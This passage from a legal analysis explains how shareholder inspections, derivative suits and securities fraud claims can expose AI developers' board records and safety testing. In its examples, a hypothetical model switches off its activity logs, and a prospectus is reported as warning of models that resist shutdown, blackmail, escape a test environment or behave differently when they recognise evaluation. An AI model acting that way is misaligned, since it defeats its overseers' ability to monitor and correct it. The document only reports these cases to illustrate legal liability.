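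Anyone can bring a challenge, including a journalist or a rival company, and the notice only has to identify the filing. If the company doesn't defend its redactions within five days, the clerk unseals the document. But a challenger who doesn't answer the company's motion within five days loses automatically, so a newspaper needs a lawyer ready to act. The judge can also make either side pay costs for a poorly justified position. For an exhibit, the first request may produce only a heavily redacted copy, which the newspaper would then have to challenge separately.

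Challenges can succeed even after a case is over. Morris James' *Delaware Court of Chancery Orders Full Public Access to Confidential Filings* describes a 2019 ruling in a dispute over the value of shares in Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company. Months after the case settled, a former stockholder who hadn't been a party asked for the sealed exhibits, and the court ordered full public access. The judge made clear that people who break Rule 5.1 can lose its protection.

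Inspection suits can also make documents public. A Hewlett-Packard shareholder seeking records about Mark Hurd's resignation attached a confidential letter to the complaint and quoted it at length. The Court of Chancery initially sealed the complaint but told Hurd to justify keeping it sealed. It found that he had not shown good cause to keep the letter secret, as the Delaware Supreme Court recounts.

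### The Meta privacy suit

The suit over Facebook users' privacy reached trial, unlike most such suits. It followed news in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. According to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures* (2025), Karen Sbriglio filed the first derivative complaint on 25 April 2018. Other shareholders asked for records before suing, and in May 2019 Vice Chancellor Slights ordered Facebook to let them inspect documents about its board's handling of privacy.

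Besides the claim about Facebook's broken promises to the FTC, the shareholders alleged that the board had overpaid in its $5 billion settlement with the agency in 2019 to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. That allegation depends heavily on what directors said to each other in private, so it was a good test of whether a suit could reveal those conversations. The shareholders sought $8 billion at one point, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, while Claims Journal (2025) gives the figure as at least $7 billion.

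The trial opened on 16 July 2025, more than seven years after the first complaint, and was scheduled to last eight days. Jeffrey Zients, a former Meta director, testified that day. The next morning, before testimony resumed, the parties announced that they had settled. WBHM's *Settlement reached in investors’ lawsuit against Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reports that they gave no details.

The settlement amount stayed sealed until a filing on 20 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025). The defendants had agreed to $190 million, payable to Meta, or about 2.4% of the $8 billion. Meta's board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection. The court had approved the deal by 8 April 2026.

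The public learned the shareholders' theory, a judge's reasons for letting it go to trial, one day of testimony and, eventually, the settlement amount. It didn't find out whether the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg, because the case settled before a judge decided. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) notes that the settlement also spared him from testifying. The low amount doesn't show whether the theory was true, because the shareholders might have accepted it if the evidence was weak, if they doubted they could prove such large losses, or if they thought they couldn't collect more.

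The timing probably wasn't a coincidence, because defendants who want to avoid testifying have the strongest reason to settle just before they would have to. A judge who reviews a settlement considers whether it is fair to the company and its shareholders, and has no duty to make sure the public learns what happened.

The sealed filings should open around spring 2029 if nobody appeals or asks for an extension. But Rule 5.1 doesn't cover material that the two sides exchanged in discovery and never filed, so any emails and interview transcripts in that category could stay private permanently.

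### Whether regulators, legislators or other litigants can get the records

A confidentiality agreement binds the shareholder who signs it. It doesn't make the records privileged, and anyone with the legal power to demand documents can still go to the company for the originals. The House committee that investigated Boeing, for example, gathered its own records. A regulator or state attorney general with subpoena power could likewise demand records from an AI developer.

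Someone injured by the developer's product could request the relevant records once their own suit reached discovery. They could start by asking for whatever the developer had already given its shareholders, which would avoid a new search. The judge in that case could still limit who sees the records. Another shareholder could send an inspection demand, but would have to satisfy Section 220 and would probably have to accept similar restrictions.

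An official first has to know that a document is worth asking for. The shareholder who has read the April presentation on testing knows this, but normally can't send it to a legislator or describe what is in it. Even with the quotations blacked out, the public version of a complaint may reveal that the safety committee met in April and saw the presentation. A legislature could then subpoena it, while an individual legislator, or a city council without subpoena power, could only ask for it.

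A regulator might also subpoena the shareholder. Confidentiality agreements commonly allow the shareholder to comply, usually after warning the company. A federal rule also forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It is less clear how far the rule helps a pension fund, which isn't an individual.

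A shareholder who wants to speak to regulators should negotiate that right before signing the confidentiality agreement, because Delaware judges demand more from a company seeking a new restriction than from one defending a restriction the shareholder has already accepted.

### Secrecy and dangerous information

Companies have some good reasons to keep inspected records private. A complaint gives one side's account, and readers may take its quotations as proven facts. A company can use the incorporated records to supply the missing context, but it has to unseal more of its own documents for the public to see it. Competitors could also learn about unreleased products. For AI developers the most serious concern is security, because publishing some records could hurt people outside the dispute.

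If the cyberattack prompt still works, publishing it would help attackers, and the public would learn almost nothing about the directors from it. Rule 5.1 doesn't mention security information, but the prompt meets all four conditions. A judge can also read the slide in private before ruling.

The slide about the four days of testing, by contrast, would not help an attacker, and it bears directly on whether the committee knew that the developer had cut its safety tests short. The developer might lose customers if the slide were published, but Rivest's case suggests that a judge would give little weight to harm that comes from people learning the truth. I expect a judge would unseal the slide if a newspaper challenged the redaction.

 

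Test results fall in between. A malicious user could learn from a high score for help with biological weapons that the model is worth trying, but the score could also show that the directors approved the release despite a clear warning. A judge could publish the score and withhold the method behind it. But the developer's own experts will usually be the people explaining the danger, and a newspaper can't easily contradict them about a slide it hasn't seen. An independent expert could read the slide for the judge.

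The danger also changes with time. A prompt stops being useful to attackers once the developer fixes the weakness it exploits or withdraws the model, so the three-year limit suits such prompts fairly well. The limit is too short for instructions for making a pathogen, so a developer would have to ask for an extension and support the request with evidence.

Redactions probably keep less from the public than inspections that never lead to a complaint. Cox and colleagues could trace no later suit for most of the inspection cases they studied. A shareholder who reads the records and decides not to sue has nothing to file, so Rule 5.1 never applies, and the confidentiality agreement may keep even worrying minutes private.

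## Whether fear of oversight suits improves or empties the written record

An inspection can only reveal what somebody wrote down, and the people who approve a board's minutes know that a shareholder may read them. Thin minutes are risky for directors. In the Blue Bell case, minutes that never mentioned listeria helped show that the board had no system for learning about it. But a plaintiff can also quote detailed minutes to prove what the directors knew.

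*Conceptualizing Caremark* lists "willful blindness" and "cosmetic compliance" among the problems that justify oversight suits. Directors are willfully blind if they avoid learning about a danger, and compliance is cosmetic if the committees and reports exist mainly for show. Fear of a suit might stop willful blindness but cause cosmetic compliance, or it might lead boards to hear bad news only in conversation, leaving no written record. The second Boeing case is a good test because Boeing's board built up its safety records after shareholders sued it for having almost none.

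### What Boeing's board received

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a board that met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety every time. Its Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers were supposed to tell directors about any significant safety incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The committee also saw reports on defects, repairs and employees' safety complaints, and the audit committee received a yearly report on the main compliance risks.

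Boeing had laid off and rehired many workers during the pandemic, and managers told the board that the company faced the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades". Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, had supplied defective parts. In October 2023 Boeing's board authorised a $100 million investment to keep Spirit operating.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries and the plane landed safely. Spirit had delivered the fuselage with bad rivets, and Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to open the plug and repair the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and the workers closed the plug without the bolts or an inspection. Boeing's directors had three years of detailed papers about its factories, but nobody at the factory had recorded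 removing the bolts.

Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma inspected Boeing's board records and sued 25 current and former directors and officers. The funds argued that the directors had ignored information from the company's reporting system and, as Debevoise notes, did not claim that Boeing lacked one.

The funds also wanted the millions of pages of documents that Boeing had handed over in a federal suit about the same accident. Speers and Wu report in *Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility* that Zurn refused the request in June 2025 because a derivative plaintiff can't use discovery to show demand futility. The case therefore depended largely on the board's formal papers.

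### Why the warnings were not red flags

To pass Zurn's test, a warning had to reach the directors, signal lawbreaking or serious harm to the company, point to misconduct similar to whatever later caused the harm, and be too clear to ignore in good faith. The funds' 95 pages of alleged red flags failed this test for several reasons.

| What the board's papers reported | Why it was not a red flag |
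|---|---|
| Inexperienced workers, repairs and work done out of sequence | These were business risks of building aircraft |
| Letters and notices from the FAA, the aviation regulator | The funds didn't show that directors knew what they were about |
| Debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools | The funds didn't connect these to the missing bolts |
| Employees wrongly certifying that they had completed production steps | Managers were already working on it |

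The FAA letters show how a vague report can protect directors. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 said that the agency had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of corrective action. The funds thought these concerned missing records of removed parts, the same failure that preceded the accident, but they inferred this from a later plea agreement. Zurn found nothing to suggest that the directors had known what the letters and notices were about. A fuller summary would have told the directors more and given the funds a better case.

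The wrongful certifications were probably the funds' best evidence. The 2022 report described an investigation of the causes, new training and simpler instructions. According to the 2023 report, the number of violations had stayed "steady" since 2021 and the work had not yet produced a meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw managers trying to solve a known problem, and failing to fix a problem is different from consciously ignoring it.

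That follows from Delaware's definition of bad faith, but it means a recorded plan can protect directors whether or not it works. On a slide, a cosmetic plan might look much like a serious one. A judge would presumably lose patience if managers presented the same failed plan year after year, though Zurn didn't say how long that would take.

The funds also claimed that the board had approved production targets it knew Boeing couldn't meet safely or legally. Zurn contrasted this with the case of the coal company Massey Energy, whose chief executive had allegedly deliberately flouted mine safety laws. The funds didn't say that Boeing's targets broke any law, and according to their own complaint, managers postponed them. In April 2022 managers forecast that Boeing would reach 38 MAX aircraft a month by the end of the year. That December they rated staffing, quality, suppliers and the state of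 the factory as yellow or red risks, and moved the target to mid-2023. If an AI developer's directors had postponed a release after bad test results, they could likewise use minutes recording that decision in their defense.

Zurn worried that the funds' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." She repeated the directors' lawyers' argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Accepting the theory would have given other boards a good reason to ask for fewer reports.

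According to Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm defended the directors, Zurn dismissed the case with prejudice, so the funds can't file a better complaint. *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court* (Corso, 2026) reported on 18 November that the funds had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the suit, so the ruling may be overturned.

### What the 2025 amendments reward

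Gaps in the minutes used to hurt directors in two ways. A judge could treat them as evidence of neglect. Duane Morris' *Yet Another Minute About Minutes* explains that in the 2020 case *Hughes v. Hu*, the Court of Chancery drew inferences for the shareholder partly from what the minutes left out. Gaps could also help shareholders get emails and other informal records. Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes* calls serious discrepancies the old "open sesame" for such requests, and says the stricter statute has since blocked one such request.

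The amendments mostly removed the second danger. Directors still need minutes that show they were paying attention, but they now lose less by leaving out the details. Speers and Wu nevertheless advise companies to keep comprehensive formal records to reduce the chance of having to produce emails or texts.

Lawyers have long given boards advice that pulls in both directions. Strine (2024), who wrote the Blue Bell ruling as chief justice, urges directors to document their important work promptly and consistently, because Delaware's judges give weight to credible minutes. But lawyers also warn boards not to record too much:

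- Wisconsin Law Journal (2013) advised leaving out what people said in a debate, since it might become "cannon fodder" for opposing lawyers. It also warned that nobody would believe minutes in which a board debated four crucial decisions "at length" in one hour.
- Skadden's *The Angel’s in the Details* (2022) recommended describing the issues in general terms, without specific questions or directors' names.
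- Sidley's *Best Practices for Minute-Taking* says that records of a problem should also describe the response, because a problem recorded alone can look like a red flag that the board ignored.
- An article in the National Law Review recommends short descriptions of routine management reports, partly so that minutes of financial briefings don't conflict with the company's public statements.

After the Boeing ruling, Debevoise added that it helps to record who is responsible for each risk and what caused it.

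Minutes written this way show an outsider what the board discussed and decided, but leave out most of the disagreement. They would look the same whether one director had urged the others to delay a release or everyone had agreed to it in five minutes. The usual defence, which is reasonable, is that people speak more freely when the minutes don't name them. But this practice also makes minutes weaker evidence of how seriously a board took a warning.

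### A written report or an oral briefing

Suppose the developer learns two weeks before release that its model switches off its own activity logs. The head of safety can send the board's safety committee a twelve-page report with the test results, or take ten minutes to describe the problem aloud.

| What happens | What a later inspection would probably find | Use in an oversight suit |
|---|---|---|
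| Written report; the committee delays the release for a repair | The report and the decision | A strong defence, even if the repair fails |
| Written report; the committee approves the release and records no response | The report and the vote | The plaintiff's best evidence, especially if the release broke a law |
| Oral briefing; the minutes name the fault and the repair | The minutes | A fair defence, without the test results |
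| Oral briefing; the minutes mention "an update on model safety" | One vague line | Very little for either side |

A written report on a model's fault helps a board committee that intends to fix it, but a committee that intends to release the model anyway is safer with an oral briefing and a vague line in the minutes. Fear of suits could therefore lead the best-behaved boards to keep the fullest records, while the boards that outsiders most need to know about write down the least.

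The committee may not know what it will do until it hears about the problem. A cautious lawyer could ask the head of safety to hold the report until it includes a plan for fixing the problem. The finished report would look better in court, but the directors would have less time to act on it before the release.

Briefing the committee orally, with only a vague line in the minutes, also makes the company harder to run well. Absent directors miss the briefing, those present can't check a figure afterwards, and the next head of safety won't know what the committee heard. Some evidence remains, since the test results and the researcher's memo still exist, and a plaintiff who reached discovery could question everyone in the room under oath. But the vague minutes make it harder for the plaintiff to reach discovery.

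A statute that required written safety reports to the board would remove most of the choice about whether to create a record. California's SB 53 does part of this by requiring quarterly reports to directors on employees' warnings.

### What boards do in practice

Law firms' advice shows what directors hear from their lawyers, but not whether they follow it. Boeing's board clearly changed, though probably more because of the two crashes than the shareholders' suit. It's also hard to say how much good the new system did, since the accident happened anyway but nobody can count any accidents that better reporting prevented.

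Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026), in *Board Overload*, studied large companies more generally, using S&P 500 proxy statements, surveys and interviews with directors. They found that boards' responsibilities had grown enormously while their capacity had barely changed. A typical board still has about ten members and meets about eight times a year, and directors may have to read hundreds of pages before a meeting. Overwhelmed directors rely on mental shortcuts and put less effort into learning about unfamiliar subjects, which for most would include AI safety.

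If that's right, longer reports may improve a board's legal defence without improving its understanding. But the numbers for size and meetings leave out committees, where much of the extra safety work may happen. Shapira and colleagues also worry that boards may neglect subjects that matter more, including product safety, because they are reluctant to drop agenda items that the law requires or that get a lot of attention.

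One proposal is for judges to set a high bar for what is important enough to trigger oversight duties, but to interpret shareholders' inspection rights generously. Zurn's ruling is broadly in line with the high bar, but Delaware's legislature has narrowed inspection rights.

Evidence about the minutes is much weaker. A good study would compare the same boards' papers before and after oversight suits revived in 2019, but companies keep those papers private. The minutes that become public in lawsuits are a poor sample because they come mostly from companies already in trouble. Even full access to the papers would not reveal warnings that managers gave only aloud. So no one can say with confidence whether fear of suits has made board records more or less candid overall.

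### AI tools that record board meetings

Software can now transcribe a board meeting and draft the minutes, which could give investigators a far better record than before. In July 2026 Goodwin reported that adoption was still early, and advised boards using these tools to treat the approved minutes as the only official record. It also advised against keeping a full transcript, or what it calls AI "super minutes", alongside the approved version. If the two differ, a plaintiff can argue that someone sanitised the minutes.

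Goodwin recommends deleting this material on a fixed schedule and stopping the deletions whenever the company has a legal duty to preserve evidence. Deleting it in response to bad news could lead to accusations of destroying evidence. The firm also cautions that transcription tools can invent remarks or attribute them to the wrong person, and that directors may say less if they expect to hear their words read back in court.

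Even if a transcript survived, a shareholder might struggle to inspect it. Approved minutes would exist, so a judge couldn't order the transcript as a substitute for them. The shareholder could argue that the part covering a vote is a record of board action, one of the records the statute lists, but no Delaware court seems to have decided this. The transcript would be much easier to get in discovery.

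Directors' own use of AI may leave a fuller written record than the meeting does. Goodwin warns that a tool may keep each question a director types into it, and that a court could order the company to produce them. A director who uploads a safety report and asks whether the model could kill someone has put in writing a worry that the minutes would probably omit. Deleting the conversation may not erase it. In one copyright case, a federal court ordered a large AI provider to preserve chats that its users had deleted, though the order excluded business customers with enterprise agreements.

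Matera also expects that the AI systems companies use to monitor compliance will create richer records that could help either side. An AI developer that monitors its models automatically might have a dated log of every alert and who opened it. Most of those logs would never go to the board, so a shareholder would usually need discovery to see them.

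## What securities fraud suits can reach, and when

A securities fraud suit can force a company to hand over activity logs, staff emails and raw test results, whether or not the board saw them. Delaware's list of inspectable records doesn't apply, and the investor doesn't have to show demand futility, because the claim belongs to the investor, not the company. But the suit must concern something the company told investors, and it usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before the investor sees these documents.

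### The discovery stay

The delay comes from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–4*, "all discovery and other proceedings shall be stayed" while a motion to dismiss is pending. A judge can lift the stay only if "particularized discovery is necessary to preserve evidence or to prevent undue prejudice". The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explains that Congress thought the cost of discovery was pushing innocent companies to settle frivolous suits. Congress also wanted to stop plaintiffs from suing first and then searching the company's files for a claim.

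Both exceptions are narrow. The statute already requires any party who knows about the allegations to keep relevant documents and data, and judges can punish deliberate failures, so a plaintiff usually needs some sign that evidence is at risk. If the defendant is an AI developer, this duty could cover test logs and meeting transcripts that the company would otherwise delete on a schedule, so those records should survive even if no outsider reads them for years.

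Disputes about undue prejudice often concern documents the company has already given to others. After WorldCom's accounting fraud emerged in 2002, a federal judge in New York let shareholders obtain documents that the company had already produced to investigators. Without them, the shareholders would have had to plan their case and negotiate knowing less than everyone else involved. Producing a second copy is also little burden for a company. Other judges refuse such requests because the statute has no exception for documents that are easy to copy. The law firm Proskauer finds it odd that courts haven't enforced the stay as strictly as the pleading rules.

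If an AI developer had given its incident files to a regulator, its shareholders could cite the WorldCom ruling. Their argument would be weaker if the developer were solvent, because WorldCom was bankrupt and several groups were competing for what remained. They would also have to ask for specific documents, because *In re MGM Mirage Securities Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 2012) treats particularity as a separate requirement.

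### Pleading what executives knew

The stay matters more because the complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and give detailed facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007), the US Supreme Court explained how strong that inference must be. Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks, and its shareholders said the chief executive had kept assuring them of strong demand while sales weakened.

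Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a judge must compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. The inference of scienter must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference" of honest conduct, so the plaintiff prevails if the two are equally compelling. The judge must also consider all the allegations together, since several weak allegations may together support a strong inference.

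The stay makes this test harder for plaintiffs to meet. Suppose an AI developer tells investors that it finishes every planned safety test before releasing a model, and a leak later shows that it skipped one. The chief executive may have lied, or she may have believed her staff had run the test. An email telling her about the omission would settle the question, but the plaintiff can't demand that email until a judge has found the inference of fraud strong enough without it.

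A researcher's memo that stopped at a vice president would help a fraud claim much less, because courts mostly look at what the people who made or approved the statement knew. A breakdown in internal reporting can therefore protect the company from such a claim.

A company can also avoid liability by staying silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission can't support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The plaintiff must identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. Vague praise seldom counts, because judges dismiss it as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on.

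*Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) describes a suit in which shareholders challenged claims that General Motors' self-driving Cruise cars were "safer than human drivers" and truly driverless. The judge dismissed some of the case as puffery but allowed an allegation that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight its cars needed. An AI developer's claim that it runs dangerous tests in isolation could be just as checkable, unlike a claim that it cares deeply about safety.

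### Whether an inspection can get round the stay

An inspection demand can supply the missing details, but only if the shareholder makes it before suing for fraud. In February 2020, two weeks before Pattern Energy's shareholders voted on selling the company, a group of investment funds sued in federal court over the documents describing the sale. Other shareholders first inspected the company's records under Section 220 and then sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The funds asked the federal court for the same records, which Pattern had already collected and produced.

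In January 2021, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused a request for records from the funds suing in *In re Pattern Energy Group Inc. Securities Litigation*. She accepted that the records might have helped the funds survive dismissal, but found that they had caused their own prejudice by choosing to sue before they had enough facts. The funds conceded that earlier rulings were divided.

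The funds couldn't simply go back and make an inspection demand either. The judge cited a 2009 case involving PMC-Sierra, in which the Court of Chancery refused an inspection to a shareholder who was already a plaintiff in a federal securities suit. Delaware courts generally don't let such plaintiffs use Section 220 to avoid the stay on discovery.

Inspecting first is slow, though. Once someone files a securities class action, they have 20 days to publish a notice, and other investors then have 60 days to apply to lead the case. The median inspection suit in Cox and colleagues' study took 193 days. An investor who waits for board minutes may lose the chance to lead the class action to someone who filed right after the share price fell. The inspection agreement may also forbid using the documents in the fraud suit. Amazon's forum condition would do this for a suit filed outside Delaware.

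Evidence from one kind of suit can still be useful in the other. If one shareholder inspects records and quotes them in a derivative complaint, a different investor can use the public version of that complaint in a fraud suit. In the other direction, Nvidia's shareholders supported their inspection demand with a former employee's account from a federal securities complaint.

### Former employees as confidential witnesses

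Plaintiffs' lawyers often hire investigators to interview former employees, then quote them in the complaint under labels such as "Former Employee 1". Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* describes a Connecticut suit that survived partly because former employees said a health data platform the company had promoted never existed. The firm sees recruiting former technical staff as an emerging strategy in AI cases.

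A judge can't question these witnesses at this stage, so each federal appeals court has its own way of deciding how much to trust them:

- The Second Circuit, which covers New York, asks whether the complaint describes the witness well enough to make it probable that someone in that job would know the facts alleged.
- The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, wants details that show the witness is reliable and has personal knowledge. The witness's statements must also point to scienter.
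- The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and New Jersey, looks at how the witness learned the facts, how detailed the account is, and whether other evidence supports it.
- The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, said in 2007 that judges must discount anonymous allegations, usually steeply. A year later it accepted a large number of well-described sources when the Tellabs case came back to it.

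A researcher who ran a failed safety test would have personal knowledge of the result. In California, the complaint would also need evidence about the executives, such as the date the researcher showed them the result.

In *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. Boeing Co.* (2013), shareholders sued over Boeing's statements about when its new 787 would first fly. The plane's wings failed a stress test in spring 2009, but the company kept saying that the first flight would take place by the end of June. On 23 June it announced a delay, and the share price fell. A judge in Chicago dismissed the complaint because it gave too little reason to think that executives had known the schedule was impossible.

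The next version of the complaint relied on a confidential source. It described him as a senior Boeing engineer who had direct access to the test files and knew that executives had seen the results. The judge let the suit proceed. Boeing then identified the source and questioned him under oath. He had worked for a contractor, not Boeing, and denied almost everything the complaint attributed to him. The judge then dismissed the case permanently.

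Judge Richard Posner upheld the dismissal for the Seventh Circuit. The plaintiffs' lawyers had never spoken to the source before filing, and their own investigator had doubts about what he had told her. Posner sent the case back so the trial judge could consider punishing the lawyers. He didn't decide whether the source had lied to the investigator or to Boeing's lawyers. A witness who still works in the industry has good reasons to take back his account once the company knows his name.

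### What a safety researcher risks

A researcher who talks to a plaintiffs' investigator about a test result often breaks a confidentiality agreement. The developer could sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, and might try to withhold shares or severance pay. Anonymity protects the researcher only partly, because the company can usually work out who attended a given meeting and may be able to demand witnesses' names once discovery opens. A court might refuse to enforce an agreement that hid illegal conduct, but the researcher would have to go through a lawsuit to find out.

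Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, depending mainly on who hears them.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 | Individuals at listed or private companies | Reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, despite any confidentiality agreement |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have already reported to the SEC | Freedom from retaliation by their employer |
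| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Reporting suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
| California's SB 53 | Staff at large developers who assess or manage critical safety risks | Reporting a serious danger or a violation of the statute to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Telling an official or a lawyer a trade secret in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law |

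None of these clearly covers an interview with an investigator who works for shareholders. The Defend Trade Secrets Act comes closest because it mentions lawyers, but it blocks only claims over trade secrets and doesn't cancel a contract. A researcher's safest choice is usually to get their own lawyer and report to the SEC. The report could lead to an investigation, but the SEC normally keeps such reports confidential, so shareholders may never hear of the test.

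### Warnings about risks that have already occurred

Companies often argue in their defense that they warned investors. In two cases about user data, the Ninth Circuit held that a warning can mislead if it describes an event as a possibility after the event has happened.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulatory scrutiny and comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google fixed the bug but did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in April and July that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug and the memo that October.

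The Ninth Circuit revived the shareholders' suit in 2021. A reasonable investor could have taken Alphabet's warnings to mean that no such problem had yet been discovered, and fixing the bug didn't make the statements accurate. The leaked memo also supplied evidence of scienter that plaintiffs rarely have at this stage. Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million in 2024. An AI developer that repaired a weakness without disclosing it would be in a similar position if its warnings still described such failures as hypothetical.

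The Ninth Circuit went further in the 2023 Facebook appeal. Facebook had warned that improper access to user data could harm its business, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The company argued that the harm to its business and reputation hadn't yet occurred. The court held that presenting the breach as hypothetical could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much damage it would do.

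Facebook appealed to the US Supreme Court, and so did Nvidia in the suit over its sales to cryptocurrency miners. The Ninth Circuit had allowed that suit to continue based on former employees' accounts and an outside expert's estimate of those sales. Nvidia argued that an expert's calculations couldn't replace internal documents the plaintiffs had never seen. The justices heard both cases in November 2024, then dismissed Facebook's that month and Nvidia's in December without deciding either question. The Ninth Circuit's rulings stand, but only courts in its western states have to follow them. Both suits began in 2018, so arguments about whether the complaints were good enough had taken about six years.

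The Second Circuit has since taken a more cautious approach. According to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), the court ruled in May 2026 that the clothing retailer Gap hadn't misled investors by warning that it might misjudge demand when it already had. Every clothing retailer misjudges demand sometimes, so no reasonable investor would have read the warning as a denial that Gap had done so. The court distinguished such ubiquitous risks from discrete events. An AI model giving a wrong answer resembles Gap's problem, while an agent breaking into another company's computers is much more like a discrete event.

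### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's public prospectus, filed in late October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings that models could resist shutdown, resort to blackmail or gain access to other organisations' systems. Flaws that one model passes to its successors could be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another warning, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

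An investor would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the general danger. The prospectus also describes some events that had already happened:

- NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* says it reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated Anthropic's coding tool in September 2025 to attack about 30 targets, with a few successes.
- Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says it cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of unintended results from giving AI autonomy.

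Anthropic had announced its agents' escape from a test environment before the listing, which makes a claim based on that escape weaker still.

A serious claim would probably need to show that Anthropic knew about an important event and left it out of its disclosures. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that there is "no assurance" its safeguards will prove adequate, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* If an internal report had already found that one of those safeguards didn't work, that warning would resemble Alphabet's. Nothing public suggests that such a report exists.

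The warning about safety testing is harder to attack. According to a September draft seen by Reuters, "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts creates a significant limitation" on assessing safety. This describes a present problem, so a plaintiff can't easily say that Anthropic treated it as hypothetical. The warning could still mislead if researchers had measured the problem and found it far worse than the wording suggests, for instance if a model passed most of its safety tests only when it recognised that it was being tested.

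Confident statements elsewhere may give plaintiffs a stronger basis for a claim. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. A promise about the future is not fraud merely because the company later breaks it. Plaintiffs would need evidence that Amodei didn't mean it at the time, such as an earlier instruction to staff to keep a fixed release date whatever the tests showed.

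Plaintiffs would also need to show that the share price fell when the truth came out. Investors may care more about lost growth than about danger. Hindustan Times reports that the Nasdaq 100 lost over $600 billion in two days in September after Amodei called for slower development, because traders expected less spending on chips. A developer that promised rapid releases while secretly planning a long safety pause could therefore face a fraud suit too.

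### Section 11 claims over a prospectus

Investors who bought shares in a public offering can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for a material falsehood or misleading omission in its registration statement, including the prospectus. They generally don't have to prove scienter or reliance, so these suits often survive motions to dismiss more easily, according to The D&O Diary.

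Suppose the developer's researcher wrote the memo in March about a model switching off its activity logs, and the developer sold shares to the public in April at $50. The prospectus warned that models "could" evade monitoring. The vice president had kept the memo to himself, so the executives who signed the prospectus did not know about the incident. In July the model deleted a customer's files, the memo leaked, and the shares fell to $35.

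A fraud claim would probably fail because the signatories had no intent to deceive, but under Section 11 their ignorance doesn't protect the company. If a judge or jury found the warning misleading and the omitted test important enough, investors could recover up to $15 a share, minus any part of the price drop that the developer proved had another cause. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the prospectus. That defense would require them to produce evidence of what they asked about safety and what they were told, which is what an outsider studying the board would want to see.

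Statements of opinion get more protection than statements of fact. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead under Section 11 if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. A developer that says it believes a model is safe could be liable if it did not disclose that it had tested the model for only a day, when investors would have expected much more testing.

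Tracing is a big practical obstacle. Buyers must show that their shares came from the offering covered by the faulty registration statement, a rule the US Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, but NPR reports that employees other than the founders could also sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. If a different registration statement or an exemption covered those shares, people who bought on the open market may be unable to tell which kind they got. Investors who bought directly from the underwriters wouldn't have this problem. Investors must also file Section 11 suits within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the falsehood, and within three years of the offering.

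The Securities Act has its own discovery stay in nearly identical words. The US Supreme Court's 2018 *Cyan* decision confirmed that plaintiffs can bring these claims in state courts, and Arnold & Porter (2019) says they went there to avoid the stay and other federal restrictions. State judges have disagreed about whether it follows them:

- A Connecticut court held that the stay applies in state court because the statute covers "any private action", A&O Shearman reports.
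- A California court decided in one paragraph that it applies only in federal court, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *State, Federal Courts Uniformity in Discovery Stays Remains Hazy After 'Cyan'*.
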